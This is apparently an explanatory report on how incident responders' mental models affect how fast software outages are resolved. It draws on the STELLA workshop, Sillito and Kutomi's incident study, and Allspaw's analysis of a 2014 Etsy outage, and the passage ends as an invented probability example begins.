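# Incident responders' mental models and recovery speed in complex software systems

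## What happens in a software outage, and what is a mental model?

A large online service, such as a shop, a bank or a messaging system, consists of many programs that run on many machines and call one another. Some part is often malfunctioning. Engineers use the term "incident" for an unplanned failure or degradation that people have to respond to. Richard Cook (2019) wrote in *ACM Queue* that problems requiring intervention occur several times a week at many companies and several times a day at others. Cook was a physician who worked for some thirty years on safety in medicine, transport, manufacturing and computing.

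Companies keep engineers on call day and night to deal with these events. The engineers who investigate an incident and act to end it are its responders. Because they can't look at failing software the way a mechanic looks at an engine, they rely on graphs, text records and their own internal picture of how the service works, which psychologists and engineers call a mental model. A better mental model seems likely to shorten an outage, but whether it does, and by how much, is an empirical question. The answer matters more as AI systems write a growing share of the code that on-call engineers must fix.

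### An outage from alert to postmortem

In an imaginary online shop, the checkout program accepts a customer's basket and calls a payment program, which contacts the bank. If no answer comes within ten seconds, the checkout sends the request again. At 16:00 one day, an engineer shortens that wait to two seconds by editing the checkout's configuration, the list of settings that a program reads and that engineers can change without changing its code.

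For two hours nothing goes wrong. Then the evening rush begins and the bank starts taking three seconds to reply. The checkout now stops waiting for payments that would have succeeded and sends them again. The extra requests slow the payment program, which causes the checkout to repeat even more requests. From 18:10 customers wait, and some abandon their baskets.

Some outages begin when engineers deploy new code or configuration. On 22 February 2022, a routine configuration rollout at the messaging company Slack crossed a tipping point at peak traffic and set off a cascading failure, according to Slack's own report, as recounted in *A Topology-Aware, Memory-Centric Architecture that Separates Root-Cause Derivation from Root-Cause Explanation* (2026). In *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) analysed thirty incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports,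 and traced ten of them to newly deployed code or configuration. Their sample leans towards memorable incidents, so the proportion may not hold for everyday ones.

At 18:20 the shop's monitoring system, which records measurements such as response times, sends an alert because too many checkouts are slow. The alert contains nothing about payments or settings. This is partly deliberate. In Google's *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise teams to base alerts on what customers experience rather than on a system's internal behaviour, because internal readings are a poor guide to whether users are being harmed. As a result, responders start with only a vague description of the problem. In the thirty incidents Sillito and Kutomi studied, none of the first notifications was highly specific.

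The alert goes to the primary engineer on the roster, or to a secondary if she does not answer. She acknowledges it at 18:24 and opens a dashboard (a page of graphs) and then the logs (records that programs write of their activity). She also opens the troubleshooting guide, a set of written steps for a known kind of incident, which recommends restarting the checkout program. She restarts it at 18:32, and the checkout speeds up for five minutes before slowing again.

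By 18:40 an engineer from the payments team has joined her. He notices that payment requests have tripled while orders have not risen, and suspects that many are repeats. They go through the day's changes, find the new setting, and restore the old one at 18:52. Engineers call returning to an earlier version a rollback. The repeats stop, but thousands of old requests are still queued, and the checkout doesn't return to its usual speed until 19:25.

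The restart and the rollback were both attempts at mitigation, which is any action that ends or reduces the harm to users, whether or not it corrects the underlying fault. Correcting the fault is called repair, and it often comes later. The shop's repair comes the following week, when an engineer changes the checkout's code so that it can repeat a request only once. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of automated tools for running services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions using the example of a faulty payment release that fills up memory and provokes retries. Restarting a machine may ease the delays for a while and leave the fault in place. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but they count recovery as complete only once the service meets its targets again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

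Three days later the shop holds a postmortem, a review to establish what happened and what the team can learn. The STELLA report (2017) came out of a SNAFUcatchers consortium workshop on how engineers handle such failures. At the companies behind it, one or two experienced people prepare the review from logs, chat histories and interviews, then lead a meeting of about an hour. Many companies, including Google, keep these reviews blameless because they believe that blaming people for unintended consequences gets in the way of learning. In the shop's meeting, a long-serving engineer remembers that the wait was originally ten seconds because the bank slows down every evening, which nobody had written down. The unlimited repeats had also been in the code for years without causing harm. In Google's *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer*, Walcer calls such a weakness a hazard, which can stay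 in a system indefinitely until conditions around it change.

### The phases of an incident

The evening's events fall into five phases, though the clock times show that they do not follow one another neatly.

| Phase | What happens | In the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm has begun, and a monitor or a person notices it | 18:10 to 18:20 |
| Assembling people | The engineers who can help hear of the problem and join | 18:20 to 18:40 |
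| Diagnosis | Responders work out what is producing the failure | 18:24 to 18:52, and again in the postmortem |
| Mitigation | Responders act to end or reduce the harm | 18:32 (restart) and 18:52 (rollback) |
| Return to normal load | Queues empty and the service regains its usual speed | 18:52 to 19:25 |

Assembling people can take longer than it did here. Where hundreds or thousands of teams share a system, as *DeepTriage* (2020) describes, an incident may pass between several of them before it reaches the one that owns the failing part. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 90.7% of incidents raised by monitors went to the right team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of those raised by people were passed to another team. Large incidents also need people to organise the others. Google appoints an incident commander to coordinate the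 response and a communications lead to keep everyone else informed, so that the operations lead can concentrate on mitigation.

Textbook accounts put incident response in a fixed order. In *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), engineers detect the anomaly, assign it to a team, identify the root cause, and then choose a mitigation based on that cause. Sillito and Kutomi, however, found that investigation and mitigation are "intertwined" in practice. Responders investigate to find a mitigation, and a failed mitigation is also evidence. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on automated diagnosis in large-scale infrastructure, gives an example. A software change that coincided with the problem made one explanation more likely. When a rollback did not restore service, responders had less reason to think the change was acting alone, and they kept refining the diagnosis during recovery.

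Some of this overlap is deliberate. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, tells engineers in a major outage to resist the instinct to look for the root cause and first make the system work as well as it can. For instance, they can divert traffic away from a broken group of machines or switch off some features. They should also save logs for later study. The chapter acknowledges that new engineers find this unsettling.

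Because the phases overlap, it is hard to measure how much of an outage is spent on diagnosis. The shop's restart happened while people were still assembling and nobody yet knew the cause, so those minutes could count towards three phases. The start and end points are also conventions. Time to mitigate, counted from detection until users are no longer harmed, was 65 minutes in the shop. A company that stopped counting at the rollback would record 32 minutes for the same outage, and one that started counting when customers were first affected would record 75. Cook goes further and argues that an incident begins when someone says it has begun and ends when someone says it has ended. That seems right for a gradual slowdown but may overstate the case for a total outage.

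### The line of representation

Cook's article includes a diagram of an online service divided by a horizontal line. The code, the tools that test and deliver it, and the machines that run it are below the line. The people and organisations that build and repair them are above it. The line consists of screens, keyboards and the other means by which people see and act on what is below. Cook named it the line of representation because people see only representations of running software. When they type a command to change the software, they also learn its effects from a screen.

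The shop's responder saw the slow checkout only as a curve that another program had drawn from response times, and she had to know what the curve measured to interpret it. If it plotted the average, a small group of customers with very long waits might hardly have moved it. Monitoring tools can also fail along with the service they measure. During Slack's outage of 4 January 2021, the company's dashboards and alerts became unavailable because they depended on the same network that was having problems. Slack's engineers later reported that much of the difficulty was understanding the core problem.

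Responders connect the readings to the hidden machinery through a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to explain what it does and predict what an action will do. At 18:30, the shop's responder believed that checkout was slow because the checkout machines were overloaded. That belief explained the graph and led her to expect that a restart would end the problem. When the slowness returned, she learned something about her model as well as about the shop. David Woods and John Allspaw (2019), in *ACM Queue*, similarly define an anomaly as a difference between what someone observes and what that person expected. An engineer without expectations could not notice that payment requests had risen out of proportion to orders.

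No one's model is complete. Cook argues that these systems are too large and change too fast for anyone's model to be both complete and current. Models also vary with role and experience. A 2020 ACM Queue study of Google's responders found that engineers who build a product turn to its logs early, while reliability engineers, who are often on call for many services, rely on a more general routine. An accurate model can therefore only mean one that is right about the part of the system that is failing, and nobody knows in advance which part that will be.

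Starr and Storey (2026) interviewed 27 professional developers for *Theory of Troubleshooting* and define troubleshooting as identifying, understanding and building a mental model of the cause of some unexpected behaviour. By that definition, responders build a model during an incident as well as bringing one to it. A team that restores service quickly and can explain the failure afterwards may have understood the system beforehand or learned it during the incident. To test whether understanding makes recovery faster, researchers therefore need to measure what responders knew before the incident.

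### Four kinds of knowledge

"Understanding the system" covers several kinds of knowledge, and an engineer can have one without the others. One is knowledge of the parts, such as that the shop has a checkout program, a payment program and a queue between them. Another is knowledge of how the parts interact, such as that a slow bank makes the checkout repeat its requests, which slows everything further. An engineer could draw a correct diagram of the shop and still not foresee this slowdown.

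A mental model can also include the reasons behind the design. The wait was ten seconds because the bank is slow in the evening, and the engineer who shortened it did not know that. Such reasons are hard to work out from code. Starr and Storey describe an experiment by Böhme and colleagues in which twelve professional engineers worked on 27 real bugs. The engineers rated four as very difficult to diagnose because certain flags, functions or data structures were undocumented. Starr and Storey take this as a sign that the engineers were struggling to infer what earlier developers had intended.

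The last part of a mental model is knowing what to do when something fails, such as how to restore an old setting or which program is safe to restart at the busiest hour. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how experienced engineers recognise a kind of fault from its symptoms and go straight to the likely cause, while a newcomer has to reason from first principles. Troubleshooting guides are meant to pass on some of this knowledge.

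Research in other fields divides troubleshooting knowledge in a similar way. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of people repairing electronic circuits, cites a scheme by Jonassen and colleagues with four layers, which are roughly topographic (where things are), functional (what they do), strategic (how to search) and procedural (which steps to take). The scheme has no separate layer for design reasons, but for software it should have one, because Cook counts knowledge of "how and why" the pieces fit together among the things that let people maintain a system. He also observes that the people who repair a service are often the ones who built it, so they tend to know the reasons without looking them up.

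With a good troubleshooting guide, someone unfamiliar with the system can take the right action without understanding the interactions behind it. An experiment in which programmers search unfamiliar code for a bug mostly tests how well they can work out the parts and their interactions, so its results may not apply to an engineer who must decide at night whether a restart is safe.

### The claim, and how it could fail

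This report tests the claim that accurate mental models shorten outages. Google's handbook supports the claim, saying that people can investigate with a generic method alone but that this is less efficient and less effective than knowing how the system should work. The STELLA report likewise found that experts' ability to manage an anomaly depended heavily on the quality of their mental model of the system. Both sources rely on the judgements of experienced people, and neither measured how much time the knowledge saved.

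One incident that Sillito and Kutomi studied comes closer to showing the effect. The responders noticed a configuration change that coincided with the failure, but they did not understand the configuration or the systems it affected and did not pursue the change. Hours later, a second team looked at the change and recognised the defect in it.

The claim could still be wrong if diagnosis takes up little of the recovery time. In another of the thirty incidents, a misconfigured notification tool delayed the alert by four hours, and the responders could not have prevented that delay by understanding the system better. In the invented shop, the first responder could have restored the old setting 28 minutes sooner if she had known everything at 18:24. The outage would still have included the four minutes before she answered the alert and most of the half-hour that the queue took to empty.

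It could also fail because recovery does not need the diagnosis. One team in the study assumed that a failed deployment had broken its web application, rolled it back without investigating, and was right. Another outage, in which a memory leak brought down a service, is harder to classify. The responders saw that a configuration change closely matched the outage in time, but they could not see how it would cause a leak, so they chose not to roll it back and spent several hours analysing memory instead. Better knowledge of the system would have shown them the connection. However, they could have rolled the change back without knowing how it caused the leak, and they recognised afterwards that doing so would have ended the outage and pointed to the cause.

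## What did the STELLA workshop find?

The SNAFUcatchers report, better known as STELLA, is based on three incidents that about 20 people discussed in New York on 14 and 15 March 2017. It is named after Winter Storm Stella, which kept the out-of-town participants from going home that week. The SNAFUcatchers consortium consisted of Etsy (an online marketplace), IBM, IEX (a stock exchange) and David Woods's research group at Ohio State University. Its members wanted to apply resilience engineering, the study of how people and organisations keep complex systems working through surprises, to the software that businesses depend on.

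Woods's group belongs to a line of research that grew after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when investigators became interested in how operators cope with a complex system that is going wrong. In the year before the workshop, its members had spent weeks watching engineers at the partner companies. At the workshop, each company presented one incident it had chosen and took questions from the other two teams. The participants met under a rule of anonymity, so outsiders don't know which incident belongs to which company.

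The group studied the incidents by process tracing, which uses records such as responders' typed commands and messages to reconstruct what they knew, what they suspected and why they acted. Researchers use it because experts are usually better at solving problems than at describing how they solved them. John Allspaw had used the same approach in 2015 to study engineers at Etsy.

### Three incidents

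The Apache incident began when a team tried to build a single new server for testing. The build failed because the available version of Apache, a program that answers requests for web pages, did not work with one of the new applications. The company built its servers with Chef, a tool that follows written instructions called recipes, so an engineer changed the recipe to fetch the newest version of Apache. The default setting applied the upgrade everywhere, although the team believed that installing one server could not affect the others. Chef checked for new instructions every ten minutes, and it began upgrading several hundred servers, where the new Apache failed to start.

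The team soon realized from the site's declining performance that their belief was wrong. They knew the source of the trouble almost immediately, and restarting Apache worked, but they needed several hours to clear up all the effects. Meanwhile, the upgrade kept spreading in stages, and they had to ask how many more servers they could lose before the site failed. The site survived because automatic updating was broken on a few servers, which had therefore kept the old version. The team learned this only in the review afterwards. The incident was long despite the quick diagnosis because it was hard to find a remedy and apply it safely.

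Diagnosis took much longer in the Travis CI incident. Travis CI, a continuous integration service that automatically builds and tests programmers' code, had become unresponsive. Hundreds of teams in the company used it every day. An alert showed that several workers, the machines that carry out the builds, could not handle their jobs, so the team looked for the fault there. They deleted a few dead workers, which changed nothing, and then shut down all of them and restarted the service, which then seemed stable. After seeing signs in the logs that something was killing the workers' processes, the team raised the limit on how many workers could run at once, again without success. Users then reported that builds were not restarting, and the team found a fast-growing queue of them. Another restart seemed to solve the problem until the original alert came back.

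The team noticed errors from RabbitMQ, the message queue that parts of the service used to pass work to one another, only after repeating the same steps. An outside supplier ran the queue, and the team learned that the supplier had just had a capacity problem in the same data centre. Although the supplier's console showed the queue as healthy and its staff said nothing was wrong, the team moved to a new queue. The service ran normally once the backlog had cleared.

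The failure appeared in the workers, and the team mistook them for its source. Errors in the logs showed that the source was elsewhere, and the successful move confirmed this. The team restored the service because they knew which part to replace, but they never got a useful answer from the supplier about what had gone wrong inside it.

In the Logstash incident, responders were trying to start a normally reliable system when they found that even listing files on their primary server took minutes. This naturally suggested a problem with the machine, but they found nothing unusual in that server, the others or the network. They rearranged the network to start the system from a backup server, which ran well at first and then slowed down too. They began preparing for a major outage.

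The source was Logstash, a program that received the primary server's log messages and passed them on to storage. It was accepting messages only occasionally, so unsent messages filled the server's network buffer and the server's own logging program began to stall. This would normally have done less damage, but the server also ran Snoopy, a program that records every command an engineer types. The company had installed Snoopy partly to provide timelines for postmortems. Each command now hung while Snoopy tried to write it to the log, and continued only after Snoopy's attempt ended.

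The responders did not consider a downstream program until late in the incident. The slowing backup server was a clue that the fault lay outside the primary machine, since two servers are unlikely to develop the same fault by chance within a short time. The responders examined the system further and found Logstash. When they stopped it, the primary server finished starting.

In all three incidents, the weaknesses had existed for weeks or months before something minor triggered them. In the two slower diagnoses, the responders first looked where the symptoms appeared. Their mistaken beliefs were reasonable, and in each case they took several actions before giving them up.

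### Why experts were surprised

According to the SNAFUcatchers, participants were experts on their own systems, yet a common reaction among them was "I didn't know that it worked this way." Woods' theorem, which opens the report, offers a general explanation: as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one person's or program's model of it falls rapidly. It is not a theorem in the formal sense, because the report contains no proof and no way to measure complexity or accuracy.

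Some arithmetic does support the idea. Adrian Colyer points out in *STELLA* (2020), his blog summary of the report, that the number of possible pairwise interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of components. If each component can be either working or failed, a system with n components has 2ⁿ possible states. Ten components give 45 pairs and 1,024 states, while twenty give 190 pairs and more than a million states. Components that never call each other can still interact through shared storage or a shared network.

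Most of these combinations never matter, so an engineer doesn't need to know them all. Their number doesn't measure how fast an engineer's mental model loses accuracy in practice, but it does explain why an engineer who studies every new component carefully can still fall behind.

A situational surprise is compatible with what people already believe about how the system works. For example, a disk may fill up on a night when nobody expected it to, but every engineer knows that disks fill up. People can anticipate such events, set alarms for them and learn from them quickly. A fundamental surprise shows that a basic belief about the system is wrong, so nobody can set an alarm for it in advance, and people have to rebuild their mental model to learn from it.

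*Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) describes a hospital outage that involved both. Shortly before midnight on a Monday, a network component failed and brought down nearly all the computing at a large academic medical centre. Staff replaced the component, but the system would not restart. It contained modules that nobody knew about, left over from an abandoned project on "high availability computing". A second, unrelated hardware fault also blocked the restart. After staff fixed that, they discovered that the abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files, and no one in the IT department could correct them.

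The hardware failure was a situational surprise, because the hospital had suffered a similar total failure 13 years earlier. The permissions were a fundamental surprise, because the IT staff had taken for granted that they understood their own systems and could maintain them.

The outage lasted 67 hours, during which the hospital cancelled 52 major procedures and diverted at least 70 ambulances. Staff fully understood the incident about 36 hours in. The gaps in their knowledge must have delayed the recovery, but almost half of the outage came after they had filled them. Wears and Webb also found that the deeper lesson stayed mostly within the IT department, while senior managers found it easier to grasp the story of a broken component.

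It is unclear how often software engineers meet fundamental surprises. The SNAFUcatchers call them rarer than ordinary surprises but, a few lines later, frequent in information technology, and they don't classify their own three cases. The Travis CI incident looks like a situational surprise, since engineers know that suppliers' services fail. The Apache incident is harder to classify because it refuted a fairly basic belief about installing a server, but the team corrected that belief quickly.

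The frequency of fundamental surprises matters because experience helps less in them. A responder whose mental model has worked for years has good reason to trust it, and may search in the wrong place for longer than someone less confident.

### When the recovery tools fail too

Responders who understand a failure may still be unable to do anything about it. The SNAFUcatchers use the term "strange loop" for a part of a system that provides a function and also depends on that function. All three incidents involved one. In the Apache incident, some monitoring tools needed Apache to run, so the team lost them during the incident. The Travis CI team normally used Travis CI itself to change the service's configuration. In the Logstash incident, the responders needed logs that Logstash was holding up, and each command they typed to investigate sent another message into the same blockage.

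The report also describes a firm that updated its website as often as twenty times a day through an automated process. Routine maintenance on that process created a fault that could have disabled it. The firm treated this as a more serious emergency than a site outage, because it relied on the process to fix everything else.

Facebook had a much larger strange loop on 4 October 2021 (Facebook, 2021). When the network linking its data centres went down, nobody could reach its DNS servers, which translate names such as website addresses into the numbers computers use, although the servers were still running. Without DNS, many of the internal tools engineers normally used to investigate and resolve outages stopped working. The separate emergency network had also failed, so Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres.

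When an engineer has to travel to a data centre to fix a fault, knowing what is wrong doesn't shorten the journey. Knowing about a strange loop can save time, but only if someone knows about it before the incident and acts on it. The Travis CI team could replace its queue because the company had already chosen another way to make changes when the service was down. The SNAFUcatchers were confident that strange loops make incidents harder to resolve, but they didn't know how companies should manage the risk.

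### Dark debt

A workshop participant proposed the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that nobody recognises until a failure reveals them. The name alludes to dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravitational effects. Programmers already use "technical debt", a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, for shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes slower. They take on technical debt knowingly, can see it in the code, and can remove it by restructuring the code.

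Dark debt lies mostly in the interactions between parts, so engineers can't find it by examining each part separately. In the Logstash incident, for example, a reviewer could have checked Snoopy thoroughly and found that it recorded commands as intended. Snoopy became dangerous only in combination with a full network buffer and a struggling program elsewhere.

The SNAFUcatchers list ten well-known failures between 2012 and 2016 that they believe had the same character, including those at the trading firm Knight Capital, the New York Stock Exchange, Delta and GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *January 28th Incident Report* (2016) describes one. After many of GitHub's servers rebooted, some did not come back, and engineers noticed that the main application was not starting on the servers that were available. They learned from the logs that it could not start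 without Redis, a data store whose servers were offline. GitHub's developers had introduced that requirement by accident.

According to iTnews' *Power disruption downed GitHub*, the engineers also spent time early in the incident strengthening the site's defences against an attack before realising there was none. Another strange loop delayed the public notice of the outage by eight minutes, because their chat system ran on servers that had rebooted.

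GitHub's outage is also a reason to doubt that dark debt is always as invisible as its name suggests. The Redis requirement was in the application's own start-up code, so someone might have noticed it by reading that code closely or by trying to start the application without Redis. The SNAFUcatchers anticipated this kind of objection and replied that companies had already used careful design, code review and thorough testing on the systems that failed. This is good evidence that these methods miss some weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether more effort or a better-informed reviewer would have found them.

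People can identify dark debt only after an incident, so nobody knows how much remains in a system or what share of incidents it causes. If nobody knew about an interaction before an incident, no responder could have had an accurate model of it. Prior knowledge could still help, but only by making it easier to work out how familiar parts were affecting one another.

### Experts who arrive late

A company can try to make up for gaps in the first responders' knowledge by bringing in someone who knows more. Some of the consortium's members required their most expert people to be on site during the busiest periods. Others called them in "cold" when the first responders decided they needed help.

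An expert who joins partway through an incident may understand the system very well but know nothing about the incident. According to the SNAFUcatchers, they usually have to find out what was happening just before the trouble began, how it first appeared, what the responders have investigated, and what their attempted remedies did, since those may have changed the situation. In the Travis CI incident, a newcomer arriving after the second restart would have seen a service that the team had already shut down, restarted and reconfigured, and would have had difficulty telling which symptoms came from the original fault.

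Someone also has to brief the expert on the incident, and that person must stop investigating to do it. When an incident requires an immediate response, the expert may not have time to learn enough to help. Some experts therefore stay in regular contact with the work even when nothing is wrong, which leaves them less time for other tasks. The SNAFUcatchers cite earlier research on expertise for this finding, and did not measure how long experts at the three companies took to catch up.

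The STELLA workshop's findings complicate the claim that accurate models of a system shorten outages, because responders also need a model of the system's present condition, which goes out of date within minutes. A junior engineer who has followed an incident from the start may be better placed to act than a senior one who has just joined.

### Holding a model or revising one

Since no one can hold a complete and current model, the SNAFUcatchers focus more on how people update their models. They quote the remark that "our skill is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately." On this view, the responders in the three incidents succeeded by starting with fragments of knowledge, using these to decide where to look, and expanding or replacing them as evidence came in, rather than by understanding the failing interactions in advance. For example, when the Travis CI alert returned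 after a restart, this was evidence against the team's explanation. People continue to update their models in postmortems.

The report emphasizes revising mental models, but it also holds that the quality of an expert's model matters a great deal. The two views are compatible because people can revise a model faster if it starts out partly right. An engineer who did not know that the primary server sent its logs to another program would have had little reason to look at Logstash.

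An engineer who built the system should recover it much faster than a skilled stranger if the mental model they bring to an incident matters most, but not much faster if the ability to revise that model matters most. The workshop could not test this, because everyone who presented an incident was experienced and was working on a familiar system.

Grayson's follow-up study, *Approaching Overload* (2019), also concluded that responders' mental models have gaps and that people update them during the response. She applied process tracing to four incidents donated by consortium members, working mainly from chat logs. Strange loops appeared again, along with faults that hid other faults and several simultaneous problems. Her results make it less likely that the workshop's three cases were oddities, but they are not a fully independent check because she worked at the same university and drew on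 incidents from the same consortium. She also selected difficult cases that involved overload. Chat logs contain only what people wrote down, so they would not show ideas that a responder silently abandoned.

### How much weight three incidents can bear

The companies picked the STELLA incidents themselves, and the SNAFUcatchers describe all of them as successfully handled, so there were no failed responses for comparison. Responders in a disastrous outage might revise their models just as quickly and still fail, but this could not be seen from the workshop's cases. Companies may also prefer to present incidents that centred on an interesting misunderstanding, which would make mistaken models seem more important than they are in everyday incidents.

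The report gives hardly any durations. It mentions that clearing up the Apache upgrade took several hours, but not how long the other two responses took or how long each mistaken belief lasted. The Travis CI team's focus on the workers might have delayed them by twenty minutes or by most of a day.

No one assessed the responders' knowledge before the incidents. The researchers inferred what people believed from what they typed and wrote while responding. That is a sensible way to reconstruct someone's reasoning but a poor test of whether good mental models produce good responses, because a responder who goes straight to the fault will appear to have had an accurate model even if the choice was partly luck.

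The three cases do provide a believable account of how an inaccurate mental model can waste time. Responders search in the wrong place, take unhelpful actions that seem sensible, and keep the model until some result contradicts it.

Measuring how mental models affect recovery speed would require people with different levels of knowledge to face comparable faults. Companies' own records are a risky substitute, because first responders resolve the easy incidents and call experts for the ones they couldn't fix. Simply comparing recovery times could therefore make the people with the best mental models look slowest.

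## How do responders get from an alarm to an explanation?

Responders to a difficult outage usually consider several explanations, and they act on some of them before they know which is right. The STELLA report describes this but gives few timestamps. Allspaw's master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), traces one outage at Etsy in enough detail to show when the main explanations appeared and what replaced them.

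*Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents* (Allspaw, 2021) uses a diagram from a 1991 NASA report to present diagnosis as a loop. People notice that a system is behaving abnormally or unexpectedly and search for a cause. They act on their best explanation so far and check whether the action works. If something unexpected happens, they revise the explanation or the plan. They may also take "safing" actions, which limit the damage while the search continues.

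Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction. People start from observations and look for the explanation that best accounts for them. Unlike a deduction, an abduction can be wrong even when every observation is correct. Responders can also choose only from explanations that somebody has thought of, which is one reason their mental models matter.

### The Etsy outage of 4 December 2014

Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers took part in the response. Allspaw combined the transcripts of their chat channels with records of the dashboards they opened, the alerts that fired and the times they changed code. He then interviewed the engineers, using cues to prompt their memories. Allspaw worked at the company, according to USENIX's *John Allspaw, Etsy*, so he was studying his own colleagues.

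During the Christmas shopping season, the outage affected the homepage that signed-in customers saw. The team responsible for that page was in a conference room, starting a lunchtime talk about how the page worked.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:06 | Several people report that the homepage is showing a generic list of popular items instead of a personal selection |
| 13:18 | An engineer notices that the request that fills the page's sidebar has become much slower |
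| 13:19 | The team discusses switching the sidebar off |
| 13:21 | An engineer posts a log entry in which a request for a shop's data fails with error code 400 |
| 13:24 | The team discusses whether a "featured shop" in the sidebar is the cause |
| 13:32 | Engineers trace the errors to requests for a single shop, which has closed |
| 13:36 | They find that a post on Etsy's blog links to the shop, and suspicion moves to the sidebar's blog module |
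| About 13:40 | An engineer from the blog's team joins, and they decide to take the post down |
| 14:00 to 14:15 | The sidebar returns with its blog module switched off |

Etsy normally kept recent responses to such requests in a cache, a temporary store that saves a program from fetching the same data repeatedly. The cache did not keep error responses, so each time the homepage loaded, the sidebar made a full request for data about a shop that no longer existed. The team left the blog module off overnight so that engineers could change the code to cache these errors too.

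Finding the cause took the team about 30 minutes from the first reports, roughly half of the outage. While others were still proposing causes, an engineer began using a setting the team had built earlier to let the homepage load without its sidebar. *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* reports that almost all of the team's activities aimed to reduce the harm and stabilise the site rather than to restore it fully at once.

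*Whispers in Chaos* (Reed, 2018), a conference talk, reproduces a map of the engineers' hypotheses. It shows about a dozen, some of them variants of one another. The engineers considered changes to the network, the database and the load balancer, which spreads requests among servers. They also considered the blog software and several ways in which a shop might be at fault. One of these ideas, that a featured shop was causing the problem, was close to the truth. A shop was involved, but it had reached the sidebar through the blog. The team took about twelve minutes to move from the first idea to the second, even though they were learning more about the errors throughout. Someone who knew every source of the sidebar's content might have made the connection sooner, but we can't tell from a single outage how much sooner.

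### Three rules of thumb

Allspaw identified three heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the team's diagnosis. The engineers first looked for a recent software change that coincided with the trouble. When they found none, they widened the search to anything they could think of that might have contributed. They then narrowed it by pursuing whichever explanation came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or a past one that had been hard to diagnose.

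A fourth rule was to rely more on colleagues' review of a change than on automated tests, and the engineers twice released changes without waiting for the tests to finish. Allspaw surveyed 32 engineers and concluded that the habit extended beyond this outage. One of them told him that returning to old code felt safer than releasing a new patch, because the old code had already run on the live site.

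Looking for a recent change first is quick, and if it succeeds, it often suggests the remedy as well. Responders at Etsy did not find the cause this way, because the trouble came from a closed shop and a blog post rather than new code. The thirty incidents that Sillito and Kutomi analysed give a rough idea of how often the habit helps. Ten began with newly deployed code or configuration and three with a change to infrastructure or routine maintenance, so a search for recent changes would have pointed towards the trigger in 13 of the 30. In another eleven, the system had exceeded some limit, such as the space in a cache, often because use had grown. The remaining six began with a hardware or system software failure.

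In the half of the sample that came from interviews, responders ended all seven deployment incidents within hours, while three of the five incidents caused by exceeded limits took days or longer. This may be partly because gradual growth leaves no obvious event for responders to find. However, the numbers are small, and adding capacity or redesigning a component can be slow even when responders know the cause.

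Sillito and Kutomi distinguished two investigation strategies. In an opportunistic search, responders jump to a likely cause because it is common or because something else changed at the same time. In a systematic search, they trace a chain of symptoms, or try to reproduce the problem in one layer of the system after another until they find where it starts. Responders combined the strategies in nine of the fifteen incidents discussed in interviews, searched only opportunistically in five, and searched only systematically in one.

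An opportunistic search can be very fast when the responder recognises a pattern. In one incident, several systems failed together, and the responder noticed that they were all in the same data centre and quickly traced the failures to a broken router. But the responder has to understand a clue as well as notice it. In two incidents described earlier, responders saw the configuration change that had caused the problem but set it aside, and lost hours because they could not explain it.

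Trying the most memorable explanation first is risky because a painful outage from last year may be easy to recall without being a likely cause today. *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* describes both cognitive fixation, in which people hold on to one idea despite signs that it is wrong, and the opposite error, "thematic vagabonding", in which they jump between ideas without examining any of them properly. A responder can't avoid both simply by being more persistent or more flexible, but it helps to know which evidence should count against an idea.

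### When the evidence misleads

Grayson charted how responders' hypotheses developed in the four incidents she studied. The top of each chart shows the hypotheses over time, with links between related ones. The actions people took and the warning signs that prompted the hypotheses appear below. A "line of commitment" separates the hypotheses that responders acted on from those they only discussed. Some of the hypotheses they acted on turned out to be false. After committing to one explanation, responders continued to propose others and act on them.

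In one of these incidents, a company's website, search and monitoring charts all slowed down before dawn. The responders tried switching to another group of servers, but soon dropped the theory that had led them to try this. Half an hour in, some blamed a cache, which keeps frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network. A network engineer, who could see measurements that the others couldn't, found that backups were filling the connection between the company's two data centres. After about an hour, someone remembered that the company had started sending its backups across this connection earlier that week. The backups ran only weekly, so the change had done no harm for days, and a responder who checked only that morning's changes would have missed it.

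In the second incident, a small share of requests was disappearing. Someone remembered a recent rule that diverted a little traffic to test machines. The responders removed those machines, but the errors continued. A network engineer later found an old rule on the same servers, and when he removed both rules, the errors stopped. The new rule had unexpectedly reactivated the old one, which was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. The recent change was therefore part of the cause, even though removing the test machines had not stopped the errors.

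A similar result misled a responder in Sillito and Kutomi's study. He correctly suspected that a new release was writing faulty data to a cache and began to roll it back. The faulty data was still in the cache, so the old version appeared to be broken too. He was not confident enough in his explanation to ignore these errors, so he abandoned the rollback. If he had understood the cache better, he would have expected the errors to continue for a while and might have finished the rollback. A mental model therefore helps people interpret tests as well as choose them, because they have to know what result to expect if each explanation is true.

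Some clues are unrelated to the incident. Hochstein, an engineer who responds to incidents for a living, points out in the open letter *Dear researchers* that large systems produce some errors even when they are working normally. During an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026, an engineer saw network data going missing between a cloud provider and the company's data centre. He announced on the public status page that an outside supplier was responsible, but the missing data had not caused the outage.

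Tests can also do damage. Allspaw wrote on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2015), that engineers often can't take a faulty component out of service to examine it, so they have to test their ideas on a system that customers are using, which may make matters worse. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, a responder trying to speed up a database copy accidentally deleted about 300 gigabytes of data, some of it permanently. In another, a rollback produced an untested combination of settings, and the service failed again.

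### An invented example: four possible causes

A mental model can save or waste time, as a simple calculation shows. In this invented example, a service has slowed down and the engineer on call can think of four possible causes: a new release (probability 0.6), a full disk (0.2), a failing supplier (0.1) and an expired security certificate (0.1). Each cause takes ten minutes to check, and the check is always right.

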